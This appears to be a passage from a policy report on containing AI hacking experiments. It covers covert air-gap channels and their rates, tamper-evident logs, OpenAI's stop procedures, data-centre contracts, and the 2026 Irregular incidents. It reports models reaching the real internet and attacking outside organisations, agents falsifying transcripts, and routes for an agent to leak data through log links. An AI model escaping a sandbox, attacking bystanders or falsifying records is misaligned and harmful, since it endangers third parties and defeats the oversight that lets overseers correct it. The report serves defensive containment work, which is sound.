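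The fastest results come from radio and light. *xLED* (2017) lists a radio channel from a computer's USB connection at 4,800 bits per second, and *LED-it-GO* (2017) reached 4,000 with a hard drive's activity light. Sound is much slower. In *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020), a power supply's noise carried up to 40 bits per second within a metre, but only 5 bits per second at six metres. Heat is slower still, and Park and colleagues give its rate in bits per hour.

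| Signal | Distance | Rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Main defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from a USB connection | More than 1 m | 4,800 bit/s | 0.05 seconds | Radio shielding | *xLED*; distance from Park and colleagues |
| Light from a hard drive | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 bit/s | 0.06 seconds | No windows, no cameras in view | *LED-it-GO* |
| Infrared light from a security camera | Tens of metres or more | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | No cameras on the isolated network | Park and colleagues |
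| Noise from a power supply | 1 m | Up to 40 bit/s | 6 seconds | Soundproofing, no phones | *POWER-SUPPLaY* |
| Changes in current on a power line | Length of the line | 10 bit/s | 26 seconds | Power filters, locked electrical panels | Park and colleagues |
| Noise from a fan | Up to 8 m | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | Soundproofing, no phones | Park and colleagues |
| Heat | 40 cm | Up to 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | Space between machines | Park and colleagues |

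Even the fastest of these channels would need 53 years to transmit the trillion-parameter model. But all of them except heat could transmit a key in less than 20 minutes. Heat would need 32 hours, which a patient spy might be willing to wait.

Park and colleagues list sound, heat and infrared light as media that can carry data both ways, so an outsider could use them to send short commands to malware behind an air gap. A security camera that the laboratory installs for protection could also serve as a channel, because a sensitive receiver could pick up data from its infrared light several hundred metres or even kilometres away.

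### Shielding and other physical defences

Governments have long treated emissions that reveal information as a spying risk. The United States calls both the problem and the measures against it TEMPEST. The main measures keep signals inside a room or weaken them until nobody outside can read them.

Thiergart and colleagues require radio shielding and power conditioning, which smooths the current so that the supply line reveals less about the machines. For racks that process covered models in a weight enclave, they also require metal enclosures that meet a National Security Agency specification. At the rates researchers have measured, sending a large model's weights out of these racks by radio would take too long to be useful. The shielding makes more sense as protection for keys and other short secrets.

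How many of the government's rules apply depends on what the developer wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues allow different measures when the only concern is theft of weights and keys than when the concerns include sabotage, misbehaving models and stolen research ideas. High-risk experiments usually need the measures for the wider set of concerns, because their most sensitive product may be a page of text. Researchers read transcripts on screens, so the room where they do this needs protection as well as the racks.

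No single barrier blocks every signal. A metal enclosure stops radio waves, but Park and colleagues note that slow changes in a processor's magnetic field pass through it. One experiment sent 256 bits this way in about six seconds over 1 to 1.5 metres. The signal fades quickly, so distance is the practical defence. Many secure sites forbid loudspeakers, but fans, power supplies and hard drives with moving parts can still leak data through sound. Solid-state drives, which have largely replaced those hard drives, don't have this problem.

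Most of these attacks also need a nearby receiver, and the easiest receivers to get into a building are devices that people carry. The usual example is a phone, but *SmartAttack* (2025) is about smartwatches, which guards are more likely to overlook. A ban on personal electronics costs far less than a shielded room and works against attacks that use radio, sound or light, provided that staff follow it and guards check.

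### From the laboratory to a working data centre

Published rates for air-gap channels are best read as upper limits. The experiments that Park and colleagues survey rest on the assumption that nothing interferes with the signal. In practice, a spy has to avoid staff, find a place for the receiver and cope with noise, and sending a short secret may take from minutes to several days. At the top rate in *LED-it-GO*, for example, the drive light sends a key in a fraction of a second, but Park and colleagues put the time for 256 bits at 10 to 100 seconds. The receiver probably accounts for most of the difference, since they identify its ability to read the light as the main limit on speed.

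Many of the experiments also used desktop computers, so their results are more relevant to the offices where researchers use the isolated network than to a server hall. A server hall has few keyboards, screens or loudspeakers, and the noise of thousands of fans would drown out one power supply. But as Lampson pointed out, noise generally slows a covert channel without closing it.

A data centre's size could also help an attacker, because the published rates are for one device. If malware controlled 1,000 drive lights and a single camera could read them all at full speed, the combined 4 megabits per second would transmit the trillion-parameter model in 23 days. This extreme case would require a thousand compromised machines and a perfect view of them, but it shows that a developer can't assume the weights are safe just because each light transmits slowly. A windowless room without cameras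 prevents this cheaply.

The shared-hardware results apply more directly to data centres, because the experiments used the kinds of GPU that data centres rent out. Zhang and colleagues found leakage on a commercial cloud, and Song and colleagues ran some of their tests on a rented server. The attacker still has to be on the same machine as the target, and the target has to use the machine in a way that leaks information.

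Covert channels also require a sender that already controls something inside the isolated system. Park and colleagues assume that malware has entered the closed network through a supplier or a deceived employee. A spy would then need both a successful break-in and a receiver within range. Signed code, screening of incoming files and guarded doors therefore reduce this risk, even though they don't block radio signals.

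An agent that writes and runs its own code weakens this protection because it is already inside. Some channels also need no special privileges, since an ordinary program can change a machine's noise, heat and power use by changing how hard the processor works. But the agent would still need someone outside who was monitoring these emissions and knew what signal to look for. Physical emissions are therefore an unlikely route for an agent acting alone, but a more plausible one for an agent that a spy has manipulated.

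Either of them would probably try the network first. In OpenAI's red-teaming, agents with the source code and documentation for the company's infrastructure looked for flaws in the supporting services that stay connected, such as logging and identity checks. They found a flaw or incorrect setting that gave limited internet access in nearly all of these services. OpenAI considers complete physical isolation unworkable for now. While such connections remain, a laboratory gains more by fixing their flaws than by shielding its racks against radio leaks.

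## Logs kept outside the isolated system

When isolation fails, a laboratory depends on its *logs*, the running records of what programs did. A typical entry lists the time, the program and what it did, such as opening a file or contacting another machine. Monitoring software reads logs during a run to spot trouble, and investigators read them afterwards to work out what happened.

A log stored on the machine it describes is weak evidence, because whoever controls the machine can change the log. An intruder may delete the entries about the break-in. An agent may edit a record only because an automatic scorer reads it. In OpenAI's July incident, agents falsified parts of some transcripts.

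The possibility of tampering mainly undermines logs that show no break-in. An entry that records a break-in is still fairly believable, since the intruder had every reason to remove it. But a log without such an entry looks the same whether nobody broke in or an intruder deleted the evidence.

### Write-once, separate and signed storage

The NIST catalogue behind the SL5 draft deals with this problem in a control called AU-9. According to Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue, AU-9 limits who may use the logging tools and requires organisations to alert named people when they detect that someone has read, changed or deleted logs without permission. NIST adds seven optional enhancements, and the first three address tampering most directly.

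The first is storage that the hardware lets a machine write to only once. Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs qualify, according to the NIST text on myctrl.tools. USB drives, tape cartridges and rewritable discs do not, even with write protection switched on, because someone can switch it off. Write-once storage doesn't protect a record before it is written, so an intruder who controls the machine can alter an entry on its way to the disc, which will then preserve the false version.

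The second enhancement stores the log on a physically separate system, so that breaking into one system does not automatically compromise the other. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* gives NIST's wording, which lets each organisation decide how often to copy the records. Separate hardware gives little protection if the same administrator password opens both machines. OpenAI's agents exploited a shared credential this way on the package service, so the log machine needs its own accounts and preferably its own staff.

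The third is cryptographic protection. The logging system can sign the log with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that nobody has changed it. The secret key must be kept off the monitored machine, or an intruder could sign a forged log.

The first SL5 draft has no controls for audit logs, because it covers only measures that take years to arrange. The omission is reasonable, since a laboratory can buy a log server much faster than it can build a Red Zone. But the link that carries the log out needs early planning, because its traffic counts towards the draft's hardware cap on outgoing data.

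### A hash chain with three entries

A *hash function* turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the latest entry and h_i is its fingerprint. The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every entry so far.

Suppose a log counts an agent's blocked attempts to reach the internet each hour, and the first three entries are 4, 250 and 7. A toy hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from h_0 = 1. An intruder changes the second entry from 250 to 3 to hide the attempts.

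| Hour | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Altered entry | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 35 | 4 | 35 |
| 2 | 250 | 338 | 3 | 91 |
| 3 | 7 | 515 | 7 | 834 |

If the intruder leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who recalculates them will get 91 for the second hour instead of 338. A more careful intruder also replaces the fingerprints, so the log looks consistent. But if someone elsewhere recorded the final fingerprint, 515, before the change, they can detect the tampering because the log now ends in 834.

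The toy function is too weak for real use, because the intruder could also change the third entry from 7 to 685 and bring the final fingerprint back to 515. Laboratories would use a function such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. Nobody has published a practical way to find such a replacement for SHA-256.

The chain protects only log entries made before the last fingerprint that left the machine. If the laboratory sends one out every hour, an intruder who arrives 55 minutes after the last one can rewrite those 55 minutes of entries unnoticed. Sending one every second would take 256 bits per second, well within the capacity of a 10 kbit/s gate.

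Ideally, someone outside the laboratory holds the fingerprints, because laboratory staff may be tempted to alter the log after an accident. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the log's contents, so an outside auditor can hold them without reading any dangerous material. If an auditor had received fingerprints of OpenAI's transcripts in July, Wijk and colleagues could have checked whether anyone had altered or removed transcripts since then.

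A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the logging system never recorded. If the system was off during the second hour, the log contains only 4 and 7. The fingerprints are 35 and 95, the auditor receives 95, and every later check succeeds. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it.

A laboratory can catch some missing events by having the logging system write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, because a gap then shows that logging stopped. To catch false entries, the laboratory needs a second record from equipment that the experiment doesn't control. At Alibaba, the cloud provider's firewall provided such a record when it flagged ROME's traffic. A cloud customer that wants to rely on the provider's records needs a contractual right to see them.

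### The log link as a way out

To keep a log outside an isolated system, the laboratory has to send out data that the agent influences. If an agent can get free text into the log, for example by causing an error message that quotes its own command, it can send out any text it chooses, and a 500-character message carries 4,000 bits.

The software that receives the log is also a target. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, let attackers take over servers by getting them to log specially written text.

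A data diode blocks all return traffic, including confirmation that log entries arrived. The sender should therefore number the entries so that the receiver can detect missing ones.

A fixed format limits what the link can carry. Suppose each entry contains only a time, a task number and one of 64 event codes. By choosing which event to trigger, an agent can send at most six bits per entry through the code. If it triggers one entry a second, a 300-character message takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If the system instead sends one code per task at a fixed moment each minute, the same message takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. The fixed moment also stops the agent from sending information through the timing of its entries, but a warning may arrive up to a minute late.

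Full transcripts don't fit this format, and at 1.6 Mbit/s for a thousand agents they would use far too much of the cap. It is safer to keep the transcripts on a separate machine inside the isolated site and send out only event codes and fingerprints.

Staff could manage to store the transcripts on write-once discs. A thousand agents write about 17 gigabytes of text a day, so a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc would last about 35 hours. If including the output of the agents' tools made the log ten times as large, staff would need about seven discs a day.

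### Dangerous material in the logs

A complete log of a hacking test may contain working attacks on software that millions of people use. Companies often collect logs from all their systems in one place so that many engineers can search them. Storing a high-risk experiment's logs there would give the most dangerous results to people who had no part in the test.

Few people should therefore be able to read the full log. NIST's text on STIGViewer gives confidentiality as another reason to store logs separately. Other AU-9 enhancements give some staff read-only access and require two people to approve deletion.

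But restricting who can read the logs can slow the response to an alert. An on-call engineer who sees only an event code for "unexpected outside connection" can't judge whether it is a false alarm, and at night the few people with access to the transcript may be asleep. The laboratory can let the engineer pause the run without reading the transcript and require someone with full access to approve a restart. Guillotine's voting rules similarly make it easier to tighten restrictions than to loosen them.

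Nobody can erase a dangerous transcript from a write-once disc, but the laboratory can encrypt each transcript before writing it and destroy the key when it no longer needs the record. Whoever holds the key can then make evidence unreadable by destroying the key, so this step should also require two people.

### From an alert to a stopped run

A log can help contain an AI system only if someone has the authority to stop the run and uses it. After its on-call staff let the June run continue despite an alert, OpenAI published time limits for responding to alerts and stopping runs.

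In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's wording allows for two successive 30-minute periods and has people pause the activity, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a single 30-minute window after which the run stops.

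The rule's main improvement is that doubt about whether an alert matters is now a reason to pause the run. Staff no longer have to prove that an alert matters before stopping the run.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the process:

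1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job.
2. When the job next asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software finds that the job has lost its permission and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, or about 1,300 words, enough for many commands.

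Still, people account for most of the possible delay:

| Stage | OpenAI's published figure | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| From suspicious activity to an alert | 30 minutes (a target) | 15 minutes |
| From the alert to a decision | 30 minutes, for the most serious alerts | About two and a half hours, including the stop |
| From the decision to the end of output | At most 35 seconds | Included above |

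If both half-hour periods run out, the agent has an hour, enough to send out 4.5 megabytes at 10 kbit/s, or about 1,500 pages of text. In the last 35 seconds it could send about 15 pages. Removing the cache would therefore help much less than shortening the decision.

Depending on the risk, OpenAI's monitoring system can already pause a job without waiting for a human decision, according to 凤凰网. Automatic pauses suit clear violations, such as a model reaching the internet from an offline environment, because no legitimate task requires that. They would interrupt more harmless runs if ambiguous behaviour also triggered them.

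Control Room covers all OpenAI research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to others. If it fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent therefore can't free itself by disabling the system. However, one fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, and engineers with a deadline might be tempted to build a way to bypass the system.

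Refusing further output does not necessarily stop what an agent has already started, such as a program that may no longer need the model. The laboratory also has to freeze the sandbox and cut its connections. If the log leaves through a data diode, the order to do so must take another route, such as a switch that cuts the power or the network.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of inference compute, which is the computing that produces a model's output, though the figure varies widely between jobs. A reinforcement learning run also uses compute to update the weights, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the whole run. If a run used 7,000 accelerators to produce output and 3,000 to update the weights, monitoring would need another 1,400, adding 14% to the total.

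The effect on OpenAI's total costs is unclear because, as The Next Web points out, the company did not say what share of its computing it monitors. In August, the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and left some training and other tool use unmonitored.

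### Australian and British expectations

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is for any organisation that tests AI for hacking ability, especially the senior leaders who authorise the tests. It treats monitoring as part of the testing harness, the controls and tools around the model. The Directorate also wants organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. A rehearsal would be an easy way to find faults like the one in September, when OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work.

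The British AI Security Institute (AISI) set its conditions, including real-time monitoring, for itself. It is more cautious towards developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to help the industry agree on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements.

The institute had already shown in July that it could stop evaluations quickly. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and the institute then stopped all related evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* puts containment at roughly one hour after discovery, which excludes the time before anyone noticed. Agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live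 internet in ten of the institute's 122 runs of the same challenge.

Neither the directorate's four key actions nor the institute's conditions include tamper-evident logs. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines call for records that nobody can alter. Both governments could reasonably add such logs to their advice, because a separate log machine and a hash chain cost little compared with monitoring, and an outside investigator needs a record that the laboratory could not have changed.

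## Contracts with data-centre operators and outside testers

Few AI developers own every data centre their models run in, and many hire outside firms to test those models for hacking ability. In both cases, another company maintains part of the barrier around an experiment, and the developer relies on a contract to make sure it does so properly.

### Four ways to rent computing

In a *shared cloud*, the operator owns the machines and divides them among many tenants, often putting several on one server. With *reserved machines*, the operator sets aside whole servers for one tenant but keeps them in the same halls as other tenants' servers. A tenant can also rent a *locked area*, usually a wire cage or a separate room in a shared building, and fill it with its own servers. Or it can lease a *whole site*, although the owner often still runs the power and cooling.

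| Arrangement | What the tenant controls | What the operator controls | What other customers usually share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | Its accounts, network rules and programs | The servers, the software that divides them, and the building | Processors, memory, storage, management network, staff, power, spare parts |
| Reserved machines | The same, plus sole use of each server | The server hardware and the building | Storage, management network, staff, power, spare parts |
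| Locked area | The servers, the network inside the area, and the list of people who may enter | The building, guards, power and cooling | Repair staff, power, cable routes |
| Whole leased site | Almost everything, depending on the lease | Often power, cooling and maintenance | Maintenance firms, parts suppliers, the electricity grid |

The management network is the easiest shared part to overlook. Most servers contain a small second computer that lets the operator restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. The management network connects these small computers, and an intruder who reaches it may be able to control many tenants' servers at once. Reserving a server does not remove this risk, but a tenant with its own locked area can run a separate management network.

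When the operator replaces a failed part, such as a drive, the old one may leave the building with a tenant's data on it, and the new one comes from a shared stock that the tenant has not inspected. Sharing a power supply is less of a risk to secrecy, because signals on a power line carry little data, but an outage could stop the monitoring before it stops the agent.

Someone also has to be responsible for anything the parties share. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England, probably through a drain that two laboratories shared.

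### Separation rules at the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department also rents from commercial clouds, so it has had to decide how much infrastructure to share with other customers. Its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* sorts data into impact levels, including Level 5 for the more sensitive unclassified information and Level 6 for information classified up to Secret.

At Level 5, software may separate defence tenants from each other and from other federal agencies. The provider must keep all of them on hardware physically separate from that of its commercial customers, or show that another method is equally secure. At Level 6, the provider needs dedicated equipment in a building approved for classified work, run by US citizens with security clearances.

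These rules depend on who shares the hardware. An AI developer could likewise let its own low-risk projects share servers while keeping other companies off the hardware that runs its hacking tests.

Even the US Department of Defense, which has its own security agencies, has had trouble controlling who maintains its machines. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but many lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice for the department after the report. Using escorts may have satisfied the rule that only approved people touch the system, but it offered little protection against harmful commands when the escorts couldn't understand them.

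### Clauses that can require isolation

A contract can require almost any kind of isolation, but whether the tenant gets it depends on whether a breach can be prevented, or at least detected in time.

| Clause | What can prevent a breach | What can reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | The tenant's own locks, in a locked area or leased site | Inspection; in a cloud, the tenant may never notice |
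| Staff access and vetting | Locks and escorts keep out unapproved people, but not dishonest approved ones | Door records; careless vetting may never show |
| Notice of changes | Very little, because the operator makes the changes | Attestation for firmware, inspection for cables |
| Subcontractors | The tenant's right to approve each one | Entry records and audits |
| Logs and audit | Sending the tenant a copy as the system writes each entry | Gaps in numbered entries |
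| Incident notice | Nothing | The tenant's own monitoring, or news from someone else |
| Emergency disconnection | A switch that the tenant controls | Rehearsals, or else the emergency itself |
| Wiping at the end of a lease | Encryption with keys that only the tenant holds | Witnessed destruction; a leftover copy may never come to light |

If prevention and detection both fail, the tenant can only claim compensation, and only if it eventually learns of the breach. Both are most likely to fail in cases of late incident notices, leftover copies and misuse by approved staff.

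Clauses on changes and subcontractors need particular care, because operators routinely update firmware, replace switches and hire repair firms. The tenant can ask for two weeks' notice of each change or new subcontractor, and the right to object. The operator's promises do not automatically bind the firms it hires, so the contract should also require the operator to impose the same terms on them.

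The operator's logs can show what the tenant's cannot, such as who entered the hall and what traffic left the building. The operator may therefore notice trouble first, as Alibaba's cloud provider did with ROME, so a contract for high-risk work should state whom the operator should call and what the operator may do if nobody answers.

Data-centre operators promise to keep customers online and often owe them credits for outages, so an engineer who sees a suspicious connection may hesitate to cut off a large customer. The contract should therefore allow the operator to disconnect the experiment in an emergency on reasonable suspicion, and owe nothing if the alarm was false.

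Over a fast connection, a thief can copy a large model's weights within hours, long before a 72-hour notice deadline. The notice period also usually starts only when the operator becomes aware of the incident, so an operator that never looks for incidents may never have to give notice.

Wiping is one of the few duties a tenant can largely take over. The tenant can encrypt everything it stores and later destroy the keys, as with write-once logs. This also makes the data unreadable on any drive that failed during the lease. Firmware needs a separate check because malicious code hidden there can survive the wipe.

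### What published contracts and company documents show

Companies with shares on US markets generally have to file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They can black out terms, probably including prices, that are not material to investors and that they treat as confidential. They can also leave out whole schedules on similar grounds. Security requirements are often in technical schedules, so the public may never see them.

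The published contract summaries are too vague to show whether the computing is isolated. In September 2025, the data-centre operator Nebius disclosed a contract worth $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft with dedicated computing capacity at a site in New Jersey. "Dedicated" means that Microsoft has reserved the capacity, but the management network, repair staff or spare parts may also serve other customers.

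Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) describes training and running models on servers built around its Nitro system, inside isolated private networks, with logs of network traffic and web-address lookups. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto separate chips. Amazon says that its staff cannot log in to these servers or read customer data held in their memory, and it has put a version of this promise into its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that contradicted the claims.

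This is much better than a bare promise, because Amazon designed the hardware so that its staff could not easily break the promise, and an outsider examined the design. But it only protects the tenant from Amazon. The tenant still sets its own network rules, and if those rules leave a route to the internet open, Nitro will carry the agent's traffic as designed, leaving the public unprotected from the agent.

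### The Irregular incidents

The best public test of contractual isolation involved Irregular, a testing firm that builds simulated company networks and has unreleased AI models try to break into them. In 2026, models from four of its customers reached the real internet during these tests and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations.

Anthropic found the problem first, by searching the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In six of the runs, Claude had attacked real systems. The search began on July 23, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company stopped all its hacking tests that day and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed the intrusion.

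Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also been involved. Google came last, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular confirmed to the press that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July.

| Developer | How it learned | Public disclosure | Reported effect on outsiders |
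|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search | July 30, with a fourth incident added in September | Access to several organisations' systems; 15 outside systems ran a harmful software package |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | August 4 | One website |
| Meta | From Irregular, by Irregular's account | August 5 | One company |
| Google | From Irregular, by Irregular's account | September 18 | Three companies' systems |

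Meta's model also changed internal systems at the company it hacked, according to a source Mann quotes in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

### Who set the boundary

Irregular and Anthropic each set only part of the boundary. Irregular built the environment and chose the name of the fictional company that the models were supposed to attack. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic attributes the difference between the prompt and the environment to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies.

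Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for an invented name that matched a real web domain, and says internet access was on by mistake. But it also says some realistic tests need controlled internet access. If a firm runs some tests online and others offline, each test needs a written specification that both sides agree to. Irregular now plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test with its customers, which suggests its earlier process left too much unclear.

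The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says that its scenario gave the models the target's internal addresses. Anthropic says that none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where the target is does not forbid it from looking elsewhere.

Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This separation protected the companies that had signed the contracts, and no customer of Irregular appears to have lost data. However, the open connection exposed organisations that were not party to the contracts.

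### Who checked it

Apparently nobody checked the test environment well enough before the runs. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that either company could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and that its monitoring had covered third-party tests least.

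Irregular had little time for checks because it typically completes a set of tests in 48 to 72 hours, and each set involves thousands of simulations. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security tools are also poorly suited to these tests, because they flag the attacks the model is supposed to carry out.

Reviewing a sample of the records would probably have missed the problem as well. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. A quick connection test from inside each environment should have caught the problem. A contract that requires this test before every run is therefore more useful here than one that gives the developer a general right to audit.

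After finding that its first search had missed the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of its work. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, which found no further cases of similar severity.

### Who answered for it

Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A Meta spokesperson quoted in Willison (2026) blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. OpenAI also attributed its incident to the test environment, but said it would review its own approach to outside testing.

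In an August 7 letter to Meta's chief executive, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) asked which isolation standards applied, who could approve a test with reduced safeguards, and whether Meta staff had watched the runs live. She called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". She seems right to put the responsibility on the developer, because Meta chose the tester, supplied the model and could have made isolation a condition of access.

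On August 7, Irregular declined to say whether other customers were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Irregular later said it had already informed all the developers involved, including Google, and had timed its report to respect its customers' own disclosure processes. Such confidentiality is normal in security testing, but here it meant that the public learned of the fourth company six weeks later.

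Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular's report contained nothing an outside reader could disprove (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). The report gave no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of people responsible for the repairs. Irregular described the disclosures as one issue arising from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Woodward objected that a shared cause does not make them a single incident, which is hard to dispute.

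Constantin argues that a misconfigured environment at one vendor is a supplier-management problem, not a case of four laboratories losing control of their models. Constantin is right about how the models got online. Anthropic said the same at first, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It changed its view in September after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and were willing to cause harm to finish the task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

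The shared supplier is itself a risk. The four competing developers all depended on the same firm for these tests, so their precautions were not independent, and one weakness affected them all.

The victims had no contract with anyone involved, so they would have to rely on general law, such as negligence or computer misuse law. In August, Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did not answer Martin's questions about whether any victims were considering legal action or whether law enforcement had been in touch.

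Public authorities have concentrated on OpenAI's separate break-in at Hugging Face. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* recounts that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about it on August 3, and that Alabama and California later issued subpoenas. California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI's agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A state can bring such a case without being party to any contract.

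### New terms for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the following:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
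- The model under test first tries to find a way out of the sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt says what is in and out of scope, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a rule even if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
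- A monitor that knows the permitted scope watches the run, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond it.

These terms are stronger than a general promise to keep the model contained, because most of them require an action that someone can check before any harm occurs. Anthropic can also enforce them by refusing access. Even though the tester runs the environment, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can stop answering the tester's requests at any time. It would lose this control if it handed over the weights.

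OpenAI's August plans cover similar topics, including scope, isolation, password handling, stop conditions and incident notices. Irregular adds that companies should agree in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident. Otherwise, lawyers may have to negotiate access while an attack is still under way.

Contracts also determine what a tester may tell the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Their employer, METR, had better terms for a later assessment. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions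 and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

The later terms are a sensible compromise. A developer has good reason to remove a working attack from a report, but a right to veto the whole report could also let it hide an embarrassing failure. For the Irregular incidents, Anthropic has agreed to an independent eight-week investigation by METR, which can be extended if both sides agree. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

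### RUSI's framework for access

In May 2026, before any of these incidents became public, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a framework for giving outside evaluators access to AI models. The framework drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

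The framework starts from a conflict between developers, who restrict access because they fear theft, and evaluators, who then lack the information they need to test the model properly. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three broad levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access shows some of the model's internal calculations. White-box access includes the weights, the design and the training data.

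They then identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator can see
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from asking the model simple questions to accessing the computers it runs on. An evaluator who can only question a model, for example, should not need the same controls as one who can copy its weights. They match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign each measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. They want evaluators to have only the access they need, for a limited time.

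Assigning each measure to someone would have helped in the Irregular case, where each company seems to have assumed that the other had set up its part correctly. But the seven risks mostly concern what people might do with access to the model, and none specifically covers a model under test attacking a bystander, which is what happened. The matrix would be more useful for hacking tests if it included harm to outsiders as an eighth risk and listed who must check the network before each run.

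The first recommendation in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. This still holds after the incidents, because without outside testers the public would depend entirely on developers' own tests, which can also fail, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's records in 2026 show. The framework does not cover testing by government regulators, who may have legal powers instead of a contract.

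### Whether contracts are enough

Supporters of contractual isolation can argue that a contract need not rely on trust. Inspectors can check the locks and cables, attestation can confirm what software the machines are running, and the operator has a reason to cooperate because it could lose a large customer. Amazon's promise about Nitro comes close to this model. Such contracts also let a small laboratory use secure facilities that it could not afford to build.

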